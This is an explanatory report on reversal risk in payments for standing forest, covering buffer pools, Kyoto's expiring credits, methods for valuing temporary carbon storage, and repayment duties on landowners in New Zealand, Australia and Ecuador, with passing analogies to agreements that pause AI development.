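# Permanence, reversal risk and buffer pools in payments for standing forest, and what they imply for AI agreements

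## Why a payment for standing forest can be undone

Forests hold carbon in wood, roots and soil, and clearing or burning them releases it as carbon dioxide. Programmes in many countries therefore pay landowners, communities and governments to keep forest standing. Some pay a yearly sum. Others issue carbon credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of, or removed from, the atmosphere. Companies and governments buy the credits and count them against their own emissions. The UN's name for the wider policy is REDD+, from "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". Under all these schemes, the trees can still be lost after the money has been paid, whether the owner fells them or a fire destroys them.

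The buyer of a forest credit gets a claim that a certain amount of carbon is stored in trees and would otherwise be in the air. To quantify that claim, a programme first estimates a reference level (often called a baseline), which is the emissions it would expect if the programme did not exist. It then measures the forest's emissions and issues credits for the difference. If the reference level is 1,000 tonnes a year and the forest emits 600, the project earns 400 credits that year. It can keep earning credits throughout its crediting period, which lasts a fixed number of years. Markets treat all credits as interchangeable, so a credit from a forest counts for as much as one from a wind farm.

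### A forest and a power station

Suppose a landowner plans to clear a wood that holds 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A programme pays the landowner to leave it standing and sells 500 credits to an airline, which uses them to offset 500 tonnes of emissions from its own fuel. A year later the landowner clears the wood anyway. In a second case, a wind farm replaces the output of a coal-fired power station that emits 500 tonnes a year, but after one year the station goes back to coal.

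| Emissions in tonnes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, no payment | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Wood, owner paid in year 1, clears in year 2 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Coal, no wind farm | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Coal, wind farm runs in year 1 only | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The wind farm still cut emissions even though the station returned to coal in year 2, because the station would have burned that year's coal anyway. The payment for the wood prevented no emissions over the two years. An owner can clear a wood only once, so the emission in year 2 is the one the airline paid to prevent. The airline's own 500 tonnes are still in the air, and nothing offsets them.

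Coal in the ground also stores carbon, and someone could dig up and burn a saved tonne later. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) *Options for addressing the risk of non-permanence for land-based mitigation* (2024) gives three reasons why crediting programmes still treat fossil fuel savings as permanent. First, coal seams and oil fields are not exposed to storms, pests and wildfire as forests are. Second, most projects that save fossil fuel also reduce demand for it, so nobody has to burn extra coal later to make up the difference. Third, to meet its climate goals, the world would have to stop using fossil fuels long before they ran out. This last reason assumes that climate policy succeeds. FAO acknowledges that if people eventually burned all the coal, saving a tonne now would only delay its burning.

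The second reason has an exception. Paying an owner to shut an oil field does not reduce the demand for oil, and the owner can reopen the field, much as a state paid to hold back on AI development could resume it. Most forest payments resemble the oil field more than the wind farm, because they keep land and timber that people still want off the market.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is the release of carbon for which a programme has already given a credit or payment. Programmes measure reversals against the reference level, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Any fall in the project's accumulated carbon gain over that level is a reversal.

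A worked case from FAO shows that a project's carbon savings can be lost without any disaster. A forest holds 160 tonnes. Without the project, clearing would release 5 tonnes a year for 30 years and then stop, because little forest would remain. This is the reference level. The project slows the loss to 3 tonnes a year, saving 30 tonnes after 15 years. A fire in year 16 releases 25 tonnes, 20 more than the reference level for that year, which cuts the saving to 10. By year 30 the saving has grown back to 38 tonnes. The reference level then drops to zero, while the project's forest goes on losing 3 tonnes a year. By year 40 the saving is down to 8 tonnes, and three more years at the same rate would eliminate it. A project that slows deforestation but never ends it can therefore lose nearly all the savings it has sold.

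Programmes sort reversals by cause. An intentional reversal is a loss that the paid party chose or could have prevented, such as logging. An unintentional one is outside its control, such as a wildfire. Some programmes call these avoidable and unavoidable reversals. The distinction usually determines who must make up the loss, but programmes draw it differently. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets minimum quality rules for credits, asked a working group to compare them. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2025) contrasts two large programmes. Verra, which runs the largest independent programme, counts illegal logging by outsiders as unavoidable if the developer can show that it could not have foreseen or controlled the logging. The US forest rules of the Climate Action Reserve, a North American programme, count a loss as unavoidable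 unless it came from the operator's negligence or intent. The working group wanted a common minimum definition. ICVCM was still working on one in 2026, when it announced a second round of talks in *Integrity Council launches follow-up work program to refine permanence requirements*.

A project could also hide a loss by stopping its monitoring, so the council's rules treat an end to monitoring as an avoidable reversal.

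### How long the carbon has to stay

Permanence, in a carbon programme, is the requirement that credited carbon stay stored for a stated period, often 40 or 100 years. Durability is how long the carbon is likely to stay stored, and how likely it is to last that long. *Buffer Pools & Beyond* (Gupton, Kuebbing and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a working group led from Yale, distinguishes "guaranteed" durability, the period for which somebody has promised to make good a loss, from "realized" durability, the time the carbon actually stayed stored. Realized durability can't be known until the carbon escapes, and then only if someone is still monitoring it, which programmes rarely do after the guarantee ends.

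The guarantee can also be shorter than it sounds. ICVCM requires at least 40 years of monitoring and compensation, but counts them from the start of the project's first crediting period, so a credit earned in year 35 may be covered for only five more years. The Climate Action Reserve instead requires 100 years of monitoring after a forest project's last credits. Most of its monitoring is therefore post-crediting monitoring, which checks for reversals after a project has stopped earning credits.

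Buyers usually set the credits against fossil carbon dioxide, which affects the climate for thousands of years, far longer than either period. *Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for Paris climate goals*, by Brunner, Hausfather and Knutti, concluded that storage for less than 1,000 years is not enough to neutralise the fossil emissions that remain in a net-zero world. Its simulations paired a billion tonnes emitted with a billion tonnes removed at the same moment and followed the climate for 500 years. Hausfather reported on Skeptical Science, a climate science website, that storage for 100 or 1,000 years did not fully cancel the emission and only permanent storage did.

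Temporary carbon storage still does some good. Dickau and Matthews (2026), in *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, ran 48 simulations in which the world stores carbon for a time and has released it all by 2100. Peak temperature fell in the scenarios where the world also cut its emissions enough to go below net zero. In the high-emission scenarios, the storage only delayed the warming. Nearly all of the temperature benefit had gone by 2100 in both cases, but roughly half of the peak benefit to sea level and ocean temperature lasted until 2300. Economists have tried to price the delay, but temporary storage is a poor offset for burning a tonne of coal.

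How long is long enough depends on what the buyer says about the credit. Gupton and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim:

- A company that says it has neutralised its fossil emissions needs storage on the scale of a thousand years or more.
- A claim to have helped lower peak warming needs much less, though the carbon has to stay put until the peak has passed.
- A company may also say only that it contributed money to climate protection, without setting the credit against any emission, and then no particular period follows.

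The first claim is the most common on the market and the one that forest credits support least. The Carbon Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?* says that credits with a finite guarantee do not, strictly speaking, fully offset fossil carbon dioxide.

Experts disagree about whether non-permanent carbon storage can offset farm emissions. *Governing permanence of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2023), from the British research programme CO2RE, says it can balance farm gases that stay in the atmosphere for less time than carbon dioxide. The NewClimate Institute's *Companies' role in scaling durable carbon dioxide removals* says it is unsuitable for neutralising methane from living sources.

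Some forest advocates reject the discount altogether. The Climate and Land Use Alliance's *Forest Mitigation a Permanent Contribution to the Paris Agreement* (2024) objects to policymakers who rank forest protection below cuts in the energy sector, and points out that forests have been taking up carbon for millions of years. That is true of forests as a class, and covering a larger area does help, since a fire that would destroy a small project may only slightly reduce the results of a whole province. But a credit belongs to a particular forest and a particular reference level, and even a country can be too small to absorb the losses. FAO notes that Canada's 2023 fires would probably have caused major reversals at national scale if Canada had been selling credits for avoided forest emissions in the years before.

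### Who bears the loss

When a credited forest is lost, the landowner, a common pool, the buyer or a government can cover the loss. If none of them does, the extra carbon stays in the atmosphere. Forest programmes differ mainly in which of these they choose to cover the loss, and for how many years.

Most programmes make the paid party, which may be the landowner or a company that develops the project, responsible for intentional reversals. It has to hand over replacement credits, which is a form of clawback. This is meant to limit moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else covers the damage. Otherwise an owner could profit from both selling the credits and felling the trees, and leave a common pool of credits to cover the loss. The requirement is hard to enforce, since the owner may be bankrupt by then or may walk away. ICVCM's rules make the common pool the fallback.

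Programmes usually cover losses from fire, storm and disease with a buffer pool. Each project contributes a share of its credits instead of selling them, and the programme cancels some of the pooled credits after a loss. As long as the pool is big enough, the other projects cover the loss with credits they could have sold. Wildfires in California have tested whether the pool there is big enough.

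Temporary credits move the burden to the buyer. They expire on a set date, and the buyer must then replace them whether or not the forest still stands.

Governments also bear some of the reversal risk, because under the Paris Agreement a country is accountable for its national emissions, and a burned forest adds to them whatever the crediting programme does. In an example from FAO, a planted forest takes up 100 tonnes by 2045 and puts 20 of its 100 credits into a buffer pool. A fire then releases 40 tonnes, and the pool cancels 40 credits. This covers the loss in the programme's accounts, but the country's emissions are still 40 tonnes higher. If the government had authorised the credits for use abroad, it could not have counted the original uptake towards its own target, but the emissions from the fire would still count against it.

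After the guarantee ends, usually nobody has to pay for a reversal, and the carbon released into the atmosphere is not compensated for. Streck, Minoli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Considering durability in carbon dioxide removal strategies for climate change mitigation* that policies and contracts tend to run for far shorter periods than scientists mean by durability.

### Seven approaches

Gupton and colleagues sort the available tools into seven approaches. The first three in the table transfer risk to another party, the next two are ways of buying, and the last two are ways of counting. For the final column, they checked the rules, as of April 2026, of seven large standards bodies, the organisations that issue credits.

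| Approach | How it works | Who mainly holds the risk | Standards bodies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer pool | Projects pay in unsold credits, which the programme cancels after a loss. | Pool manager | 7 |
| Insurance | An insurer pays cash or replacement credits after a covered loss. | Insurer | 1 (pilot) |
| Carbon trust fund | A fee on each credit goes into an invested fund that pays for replacements or for care of the land. | Trust | 1 (pilot) |
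| Vertical stacking | The buyer buys more credits than it needs at the start, expecting some to fail. | Buyer | Not applicable |
| Horizontal stacking | The buyer buys a new credit whenever an old one fails or runs out. | Buyer | Not applicable |
| Risk-weighted accounting | A manager scores credits by risk and blends them into a portfolio. | Portfolio manager | 0 |
| Time-weighted accounting | The issuer gives credit according to how long each tonne has stayed stored. | Credit issuer | 1 |

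No row in the table puts the risk mainly on the landowner. Gupton and colleagues mention the developer's duty to replace lost credits, but only as a background rule, not as a separate approach. They also leave out jurisdictional programmes, which credit a whole country, state or province, and payments made outside carbon markets. FAO adds a tool missing from the table, the issuance deduction, in which a programme credits only part of the carbon saved and treats the rest as cover for future losses. This is cheap to run because nobody has to monitor the forest afterwards, but for the same reason it gives the owner no incentive to keep the trees.

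The seven also depend on someone still being around to pay. Private insurance policies for carbon credits typically run for one to five years, while the guarantees run for 40 or 100 years. A buyer who plans to renew credits for decades may go bankrupt or be sold, and a standards body can close.

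## Kyoto's expiring credits and later ways of pricing temporary storage

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set emission limits for rich countries for 2008 to 2012. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let those countries meet part of their targets with credits from projects in poorer ones. Governments argued over whether forests should count. The World Bank's BioCarbon Fund, an early buyer of forest credits, wrote in *BioCarbon Fund Experience* (2011) that one of the governments' main worries about forestry was that trees could lose their carbon again. In 2001 the governments compromised by allowing projects to earn credits for planting trees, but not for preventing deforestation, in the 2008 to 2012 period.

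Fear of reversals cannot be the whole reason, because planted forests can burn too. The preamble to the tree-planting rules, UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for afforestation and reforestation project activities* (2003), also lists leakage (clearing that moves elsewhere) and uncertain measurement among the problems. Credits for avoided deforestation depend heavily on the reference level, while planting at least starts from land with few trees.

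Even tree planting qualified only under tight conditions. In each of the five years, a country could use forest credits equal to no more than 1% of its base-year emissions, and the credits would expire.

### Two credits with an end date

Each project had to choose one of two kinds of temporary credit and keep it for the whole crediting period, which was either 30 years or 20 years renewable twice. A temporary certified emission reduction (tCER) expired at the end of the Kyoto commitment period after the one in which the CDM issued it, so with five-year periods it lasted five to ten years. A long-term certified emission reduction (lCER) lasted until the end of the project's last crediting period, which could be 60 years after planting.

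An independent auditor measured the forest, first at a time the developer chose and then every five years. At each check, a tCER project received credits for all the carbon it had gained since the start, because its earlier credits would expire. An lCER project received credits only for the carbon it had gained since the previous check. The table shows an invented project with a fire between its second and third checks.

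| Check | Carbon gained since the start (tonnes) | Under tCERs | Under lCERs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 issued | 100 issued |
| Second | 180 | 180 issued | 80 issued |
| Third, after the fire | 150 | 150 issued | None issued; holders replace 30 |

Countries that used the 180 tCERs from the second check must replace them all before they expire. They can buy the project's 150 new tCERs, if the owner will sell, but must find the other 30 elsewhere. With lCERs, 150 of the 180 credits stay valid, and the countries holding the lCERs have 30 days to replace the other 30. Each country's share of the loss is proportional to its holding, so a country with 60 of the 180 lCERs would replace ten.

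A country could replace a tCER with another tCER, an ordinary CDM credit or part of its own national emission allowance. An lCER that reached its end date had to be replaced with a permanent unit. If an lCER project didn't submit its five-yearly report within 120 days of a reminder, holders had to replace every lCER from that project, so a developer couldn't protect them by not reporting a loss. Auditors also had to check that owners weren't timing harvests so that each measurement fell when the trees held the most carbon.

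The country that had used the credit had to replace it. A landowner who cut down the trees lost future sales but owed nothing under these rules. An electronic log sent the country a notice a month before the credit expired. If the country failed to act, the log sent a record to the treaty's reviewers, and the CDM's board made it public.

### Why hardly anyone bought them

By late 2011, buyers had contracted for 7.8 million tonnes of CDM forest credits, worth $32.2 million, but the CDM had not yet issued any tCERs. The BioCarbon Fund was paying $4 to $5 a tonne, and a market survey put the average price at $4.27. Voluntary buyers, who had no legal target to meet, had by then bought 61.6 million tonnes of forest credits. Avoided-deforestation credits sold for about $5 a tonne, so the two markets differed more in demand than in price. FAO reports that tree planting made up less than 1% of registered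 CDM activities in the end.

All the developers in the BioCarbon Fund's portfolio chose tCERs, including one that had first signed a contract for lCERs. The fund compared the two for a 4,000-hectare plantation, assuming a price of $5 for either credit, and found that tCERs would bring in about $2.8 million by 2017 against $1.76 million for lCERs. tCERs earn more because the owner can sell the same stored tonnes again after each expiry. The fund had no market price for lCERs because nobody was trading them, but assuming equal prices favours tCERs, since a credit that lasts for decades ought to cost more than one that lasts five years.

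Anyone who bought a temporary credit would later have to buy a permanent one to replace it, at a price nobody knew. The fund's investors agreed to buy tCERs only because the World Bank could package them with replacement credits from its other projects. In one deal, the investors still wanted a bank guarantee that replacement credits would arrive over the next seven years. Local banks refused to cover so long a period, and the seller would not pay for a four-year guarantee, which would have cost 2% of the sum covered.

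The European Union did the most to reduce demand by barring companies from using forest credits in its emissions trading system, which opened in 2005 and was the largest market for CDM credits. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that temporary, reversible storage could undermine the system and leave member states liable for the losses. Dutschke and Schlamadinger had proposed ways to make expiring credits interchangeable with European allowances, but the EU kept the ban. Governments could still buy the credits for their own targets, but few did.

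The rules were also hard on sellers. A project could issue credits only once per commitment period, but most of the costs of planting come at the start, so the BioCarbon Fund had to pay its projects yearly advances. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, noted that several projects were waiting so they could issue as many credits as possible in the second period. After the last crediting period, a project could issue no more tCERs, so an owner who had depended on them would have a reason to clear the land.

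Kyoto's second period ran until 2020. A tCER issued in that period was due to expire at the end of a third, but governments never agreed on one. FAO concludes that compensation for reversals will no longer happen under the protocol.

The expiry date may not explain all of this, because the same projects also faced the EU's ban, doubt about what would follow 2012 and the CDM's slow paperwork at the same time. No other crediting programme has tried temporary credits, so there is no second case to compare.

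### What a delay is worth

The BioCarbon Fund calculated what to pay for a tCER by subtracting the discounted price of a permanent credit bought later from the current price of one. The same calculation works for any length of storage.

Say a buyer has to cover one tonne of emissions, and a permanent credit costs P today. The price rises at a rate g each year. The buyer can pay P now, or use a temporary credit for T years and then pay P × (1+g)^T for a permanent one. Money set aside in the meantime grows at the discount rate, r, so the later purchase costs only P × ((1+g)/(1+r))^T in today's money. The most the buyer should pay for the temporary credit is the difference between the two. As a share of the permanent price, that is:

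**Value of T years of storage = 1 − ((1+g)/(1+r))^T**

If the price stays flat and the discount rate is 5%, five years of storage is worth 1 − (1/1.05)^5, or about 22% of a permanent tonne. When a permanent credit costs $10, a five-year one is worth about $2.20. If the price rises 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, 30 years of storage is worth 1 − (1.02/1.03)^30, or about 25% of a permanent tonne, so about four tonnes stored for 30 years are worth one permanent tonne.

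| Growth in price (g) | Discount rate (r) | 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 22% | 77% | 99% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 58% | 94% |
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 25% | 62% |
| 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of the permanent credit price matters as much as the number of years. If the two rates are equal, waiting saves the buyer nothing, so temporary storage is worthless to them. If the price rises faster, the buyer should get the permanent credit immediately. The BioCarbon Fund's investors tried to buy their replacement credits as early as they could, mainly because they didn't trust any price forecast.

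The formula also works with damage in place of price. If g is the yearly growth in the damage a tonne does, the result is what society gains by postponing that damage. In principle, one could value a delay in AI development the same way. The price and damage versions both hold only if the storage lasts T years.

### Tonne-years

A simpler method multiplies tonnes by years. One hundred tonnes stored for ten years make 1,000 tonne-years. If a programme treats 100 tonne-years as equal to one permanent tonne, the project earns ten credits. Gupton and colleagues found that proposed ratios have ranged from 30 to 150. The same project would earn about 33 credits at the lowest ratio and fewer than seven at the highest.

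To set the ratio, researchers usually choose a time horizon, often 100 years, and add up how much of an emitted tonne is still in the air in each year until then. They don't count warming after the horizon, so a short horizon makes the emission look less harmful and temporary storage look better.

The Climate Action Reserve is the only large standards body that allows tonne-year crediting. Each tonne earns a hundredth of a credit for every year in storage. An owner who commits to 30 years gets 0.3 of a credit per tonne at the start, but has to make good any reversal during that time. Australia's scheme also gives fewer credits for a shorter commitment. When a credit instead covers only years that have already passed, a later fire can't undo it, and nobody has to guarantee the forest afterwards.

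That convenience makes it easier to sell storage that would have happened anyway. A landowner who already planned to fell a wood in ten years could collect tonne-years until then without changing anything. Two environmental economists, Ben Groom and Frank Venmans, raised a different objection in October 2022, when the UN body that runs the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism was considering tonne-years. They told it that such physical measures contain hidden assumptions about discounting and damage. The Climate Action Reserve's ratio, for example, gives full weight to each of the first 100 years and none to the 101st. The UN body later dropped the idea. FAO says this was because tonne-years were incompatible with a limit on total emissions.

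### The social value of offsets

In *The social value of offsets* (*Nature*, 2023), Groom and Venmans value temporary storage using the social cost of carbon, which is all the future damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. They treat temporary storage as a permanent removal now followed by an emission later, so its value is the social cost of carbon today minus the discounted social cost at the time of release.

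In the working paper version of their study, Groom and Venmans (2022) ran 256 combinations of carbon and temperature models for a project that takes carbon dioxide out of the air in 2020 and puts it back in 2070. Temperature drops soon after the removal and returns to its old path soon after the release, so society gets about 50 years of slightly less warming.

Older studies often valued such a project at zero because they assumed that the carbon price rises at the discount rate, as it does in models that find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. The last row of the table above shows the result. Groom and Venmans reply that this price measures the cost of cutting emissions and leaves out the damage emissions do. They show that the social cost of carbon always rises more slowly than the discount rate. Each year, the remaining damage gets a year closer and so counts for more, but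 the past year's damage drops out of the sum. On this view, a delay always has some value to society, even when a buyer in a carbon market would rightly pay nothing for it.

With a discount rate of 3.2% and warming held to 1.8°C by 2100, they value 50 years of certain storage at 44% of a permanent tonne. If warming reaches 3.1°C, the figure falls to 34%, because the carbon is released into a hotter world where each tonne does more harm. Adding a 0.5% yearly risk that the project stops working lowers the 44% to 40%, which gives their rule of thumb that 2.5 tonnes stored for 50 years equal one permanent tonne. The published article gives a range of two to three temporary tonnes for each permanent one.

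The 0.5% looks optimistic. It covers only the risk that the project makes no difference, assuming that buffer pools deal with fire and disease. The paper's own survey of the evidence puts the risk of cancelled contracts and political upheaval at 1% to 4% a year. In the 30-year example above, a 2% yearly chance of losing the forest would cut the value from about 25% to about 19%, so the buyer would need about five tonnes instead of four.

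Groom and Venmans want to use the ratio to replace promises that nobody can keep. LSE's *The social value of offsets*, a summary for general readers, describes the usual one-for-one offset as an "eternal contract", since the forest would have to stand for ever to match the emission. Under their plan, a developer commits 2.5 tonnes for 50 years and then has no further obligation. If the forest would still be at risk without payment, the developer can sell a new 50-year contract for it. The method also covers the reverse case, in which a company emits a tonne now and promises to remove it in 50 years. The University of Exeter's *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction* (2023) says such a company should pay 33% of today's carbon price for the damage done in between.

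### Crediting against a forecast of losses

A fixed 50-year term suits a contract better than a forest, which tends to lose carbon gradually. In *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, Balmford, Keshav and colleagues (2023), including Groom and Venmans, proposed that a programme forecast the losses when it issues a credit, subtract the damage those losses would cause from the credit's value, and correct the forecast later.

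A project might save 100 tonnes in its first ten years, compared with similar unprotected forests. The programme makes a deliberately pessimistic forecast, called a release schedule, in which half of the saving is lost ten years later and the rest five years after that. With g at 2% and r at 3%, the formula gives each credit a value of 1 − (0.5 × 0.907) − (0.5 × 0.864), or about 11% of a permanent tonne. A buyer would need almost nine of these credits to offset one tonne.

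Suppose that when the programme measures again ten years later, the project has lost nothing and has saved another 100 tonnes. It earns 150 credits, 100 for the new saving and 50 because the loss that the programme had forecast and deducted did not happen. If the project had instead saved nothing new and lost 20 tonnes of its earlier saving, it would earn 30 credits, because the forecast loss was 50. If it had lost more than 50 tonnes, the programme would deduct the excess from the project's future credits or, if there were none, take it from a shared insurance pool.

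The owner therefore has a reason to protect carbon it has already sold. Balmford and colleagues think buffer pools lack this incentive, because they rely on future owners to prevent losses but pay them nothing for doing so. Their own plan still needs a pool for the worst cases and somebody to keep measuring the carbon. It also needs a balanced forecast, since developers will stay away if the forecast is too pessimistic and buyers will if it is too optimistic.

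They tried the method on three typical 40-year projects: one that slows deforestation, a fast-growing timber plantation, and a restored woodland with a 2% chance of burning down each year. At a 3% discount rate, a credit from these projects was worth between 0.26 and 0.39 of a permanent tonne. After further corrections for exaggerated carbon savings and for clearing that moves elsewhere, the equivalent of one permanent tonne cost $80 to $160. That cost rises steeply if the discount rate is below 2%. Storage deep underground averaged about $140 a tonne at the time, and some sellers charged around $1,000. Forests could therefore still compete on price, though at many times the $4 or $5 that the BioCarbon Fund had paid.

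### Postponed warming is not avoided warming

All these methods let a buyer offset a permanent emission with temporary storage. Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, argue that this produces false claims, because a delayed emission builds up in the atmosphere like any other.

In the four-for-one case, an airline emits one tonne and pays to keep four tonnes in a forest that would otherwise be cleared at once. Thirty years later the owner clears it. Until then, the world has emitted three tonnes less than it would have without the flight and the payment. After that it has emitted one tonne more, and the extra warming lasts for centuries. The formula counts the early benefit as offsetting the later harm, but the airline has not reached net zero.

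Peak warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total and hardly at all on when they emit it. FAO points out that discounting could let the world pass 1.5°C if it did so late enough. A 2023 report on temporary storage by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch suggests that carbon is better treated as a side benefit of protecting forests, whose other benefits probably matter as much or more.

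Balmford and colleagues answer with a comparison from medicine. Suppose a government wants people born after 2050 to live to 100. A treatment that gives people alive today an extra year does nothing for that target, but most of them would still be glad to have it. This is a good argument for paying for temporary storage, but a weaker one for using it as an offset. The treatment doesn't shorten anyone else's life, whereas the tonne the airline emitted keeps warming the planet for people born after the forest is gone.

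A better reply is that the two sides are measuring different things. Groom and Venmans claim only that the benefits and harms have equal value once they are discounted and added up over time. Balmford and colleagues would keep a separate account of the physical effects to track progress towards temperature goals. A government using both accounts could reasonably decide that 30 cooler years are worth buying. But Brander and Broekhoff are right to object when a company reports a discounted credit as a cancelled emission, because that uses the economic account to make a physical claim. They agree that temporary storage has value, especially because it allows more time for permanent cuts.

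Temporary storage may be better suited to offsetting methane, because most of methane's warming fades within decades. Venmans, Rickels and Groom, in *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, calculate that removing about 87 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 30 years would offset one tonne of methane. The cooling would come at about the same time as the methane's warming, so the burden would not be passed on to future generations.

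For carbon dioxide, Brander offered two alternatives in Mongabay's *Can impermanent carbon credits really offset forever emissions* (2023). Forest credits could trade in a separate market from permanent ones, or they could expire after a set time. The second option resembles Kyoto's expiring credits. An expiring credit answers the objection only if some institution still exists to make the buyer deal with the tonne when the credit runs out.

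## Repayment duties on landowners in New Zealand, Australia and Ecuador

Under Kyoto's rules, a landowner who felled credited trees owed nothing, but New Zealand, Australia and Ecuador each require an owner who clears the forest to pay. Ecuador demands back part of the cash it has paid out, and Australia demands back its credits. New Zealand charges for all the carbon in the cleared trees, and this charge can be many times what the owner received.

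### New Zealand

In New Zealand's emissions trading scheme (ETS), polluters surrender one unit for each tonne they emit. According to *Including forestry in an emissions trading scheme*, New Zealand is the only country to have made forest landowners full participants in such a scheme. Owners who plant new forests can earn units as the trees grow. Owners of forest that already stood in 1990 cannot earn units but may owe them if they clear it.

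The charge applies only to land that was forest at the end of 1989 and held mostly exotic species at the end of 2007, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' guidance, *What pre-1990 forest land is*. In practice this means pine plantations. Land that was mainly native forest in 2007 is outside the scheme.

Before the ETS, plantation owners could turn their land into pasture without penalty. In 2010 the government offered them free units to compensate for losing that freedom. Most land qualified for 60 units per hectare. Land that had changed hands since November 2002 got 39, and certain forests transferred to Māori tribes in Treaty settlements from 2008 got 18. The units arrived in two batches. Interpine's note *ETS pre90 forest land owner update Aug 2013* (2013) explained that forest owners could sell the units tax free or keep them to meet a future liability.

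In New Zealand, an owner can fell every tree and owe nothing if the forest grows back. The Ministry for Primary Industries counts land as deforested if the owner converts it to another use, such as pasture or housing, or if new trees fail to reach a set density and growth rate in time. The rule therefore protects the use of the land as forest but allows carbon to be lost at every harvest.

To work out the bill, the owner looks up the carbon per hectare for the forest's type and age in an official table, then multiplies it by the area. Radiata pine, the main plantation species, can hold up to 814 tonnes per hectare at age 28. The table below uses NZ$50 a unit, a round figure within the range of prices since 2021.

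| Per hectare | Units | Value at NZ$50 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Received, most land | 60 | NZ$3,000 |
| Received, land that changed hands since November 2002 | 39 | NZ$1,950 |
| Received, certain Treaty settlement land | 18 | NZ$900 |
| Owed on clearing 28-year-old pine | up to 814 | up to NZ$40,700 |

An owner who kept all 60 units could cover about 7% of the bill. The size of the debt does not depend on the size of the payment, so the New Zealand duty is closer to a tax on clearing than to a clawback. The duty also has no end date.

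The deterrent depends on the price of a unit. Suppose a hectare is worth NZ$15,000 more as pasture than as forest, after the cost of removing the stumps. Clearing it then pays only if units cost less than about NZ$18. In early 2013, when participants could also use cheap imported Kyoto credits, units cost only a few dollars. At NZ$4 a unit, the charge for clearing that hectare would have been NZ$3,256, which would have done little to deter a plantation owner from switching to dairy farming.

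An owner who wants to build on forest land can also apply to plant a replacement forest elsewhere. The new forest must be able to store at least as much carbon as the old one, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *To offset your pre-1990 forest land deforestation, your application must be approved*. If the owner clears the new forest before the old one's usual rotation has passed, they must pay for the carbon in the old forest. After that, they pay for the carbon in the new forest instead, according to the ministry's *If you decide to deforest the land you've planted as offsetting land*.

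Landowners, including public bodies, have to pay only if they clear more than 2 hectares in total. *Planning policy manual guidance on ETS forestry requirements*, written for staff of the national transport agency (NZTA), warns that the agency's clearings across the country count towards a single total. A completed road project can therefore become liable when another project pushes the agency over the limit.

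### Australia

Under Australia's Carbon Credits (Carbon Farming Initiative) Act 2011, the developer of a project that earns credits by storing carbon in vegetation or soil must choose at the start to maintain the carbon for either 25 or 100 years. The developer may be the landowner or a specialist company. The period begins when the project receives its first credits, so a credit issued near the end of a 25-year commitment is guaranteed for only a short time. ICVCM's 40-year rule has the same weakness.

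Before it issues credits, the government deducts 5% from every storage project's total as general cover for reversals, and normally another 20% if the project has a 25-year commitment. A project that stores 1,000 tonnes gets 950 credits if it commits for 100 years and 750 if it commits for 25. The 5% is an issuance deduction of the kind FAO describes, not a buffer pool like California's.

The shorter commitment earns 79% as many credits for a quarter of the time. The formula for the value of a delay gives a way to check whether that is fair:

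| Growth in carbon price | Discount rate | Value of 25 years' storage as a share of 100 years' |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 71% |
| 2% | 5% | 55% |
| 2% | 3% | 35% |

Under all three sets of assumptions, the 20% deduction is too small if the owner clears the land as soon as the commitment ends. It looks more reasonable if most of the forests survive for decades afterwards, but nobody will know whether they do for some time. Buyers cannot easily price the difference, because a credit from a 25-year project counts for as much as one from a 100-year project.

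The Clean Energy Regulator, which runs the scheme, can require a developer to hand back credits in several situations:

- The developer obtained the credits with false or misleading information.
- The project ends before its commitment does.
- The stored carbon falls substantially because of something the developer did or could reasonably have controlled.
- A natural event or an outsider destroys the carbon, and the developer doesn't take reasonable steps to restore it.

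After a bushfire, a developer who lets the forest recover owes nothing, but the project earns no new credits until the carbon returns to its earlier level. The regulator can demand no more credits than the project has received. In the example above, a developer who chose 25 years and clears all 1,000 tonnes within that time has to return 750 credits. The deductions cover the other 250 tonnes, for which nobody received credits.

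A developer who has already sold the credits must buy others to replace them, so the cost of repayment rises with the price of credits. If the 750 credits sold for A$20 each and now cost A$40, the developer received A$15,000 and has to spend A$30,000. This strengthens the deterrent when carbon is expensive, but it also exposes honest owners who have to leave early to an unpredictable cost.

If a developer fails to hand the credits back, the regulator can place a carbon maintenance obligation on the land. The obligation forbids anyone, including a later owner, from reducing the carbon below a set level. It is a useful fallback when the developer is a bankrupt company, since the land is still there. But it can only protect the carbon that remains, and a cleared forest may have little left.

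### Ecuador

Ecuador's government launched Socio Bosque ("forest partner") in 2008 to pay individuals and communities cash for keeping native forest and high-altitude grassland intact. The program issues no credits to landowners. Its first operating manual, Ministerio del Ambiente's *Acuerdo Nº 177*, set a target of protecting more than 3 million hectares within seven years. In July 2026 the environment ministry reported 1.8 million hectares under about 2,500 agreements, according to La República's *Ecuador impulsa la conservación de bosques con incentivos* (2026).

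Contracts last 20 years and are renewable. The original rates were US$30 per hectare a year for the first 50 hectares and US$20 for the next 50, falling in steps to US$0.50 for land beyond 10,000 hectares. In 2011 the Ministerio del Ambiente's *Acuerdo Nº 130* raised the rate for individuals with no more than 20 hectares to as much as US$60. It also required owners to enter the contract in the property register, so that a buyer could see it. An owner who sells must make the buyer continue the contract, or the ministry treats the sale as an early exit.

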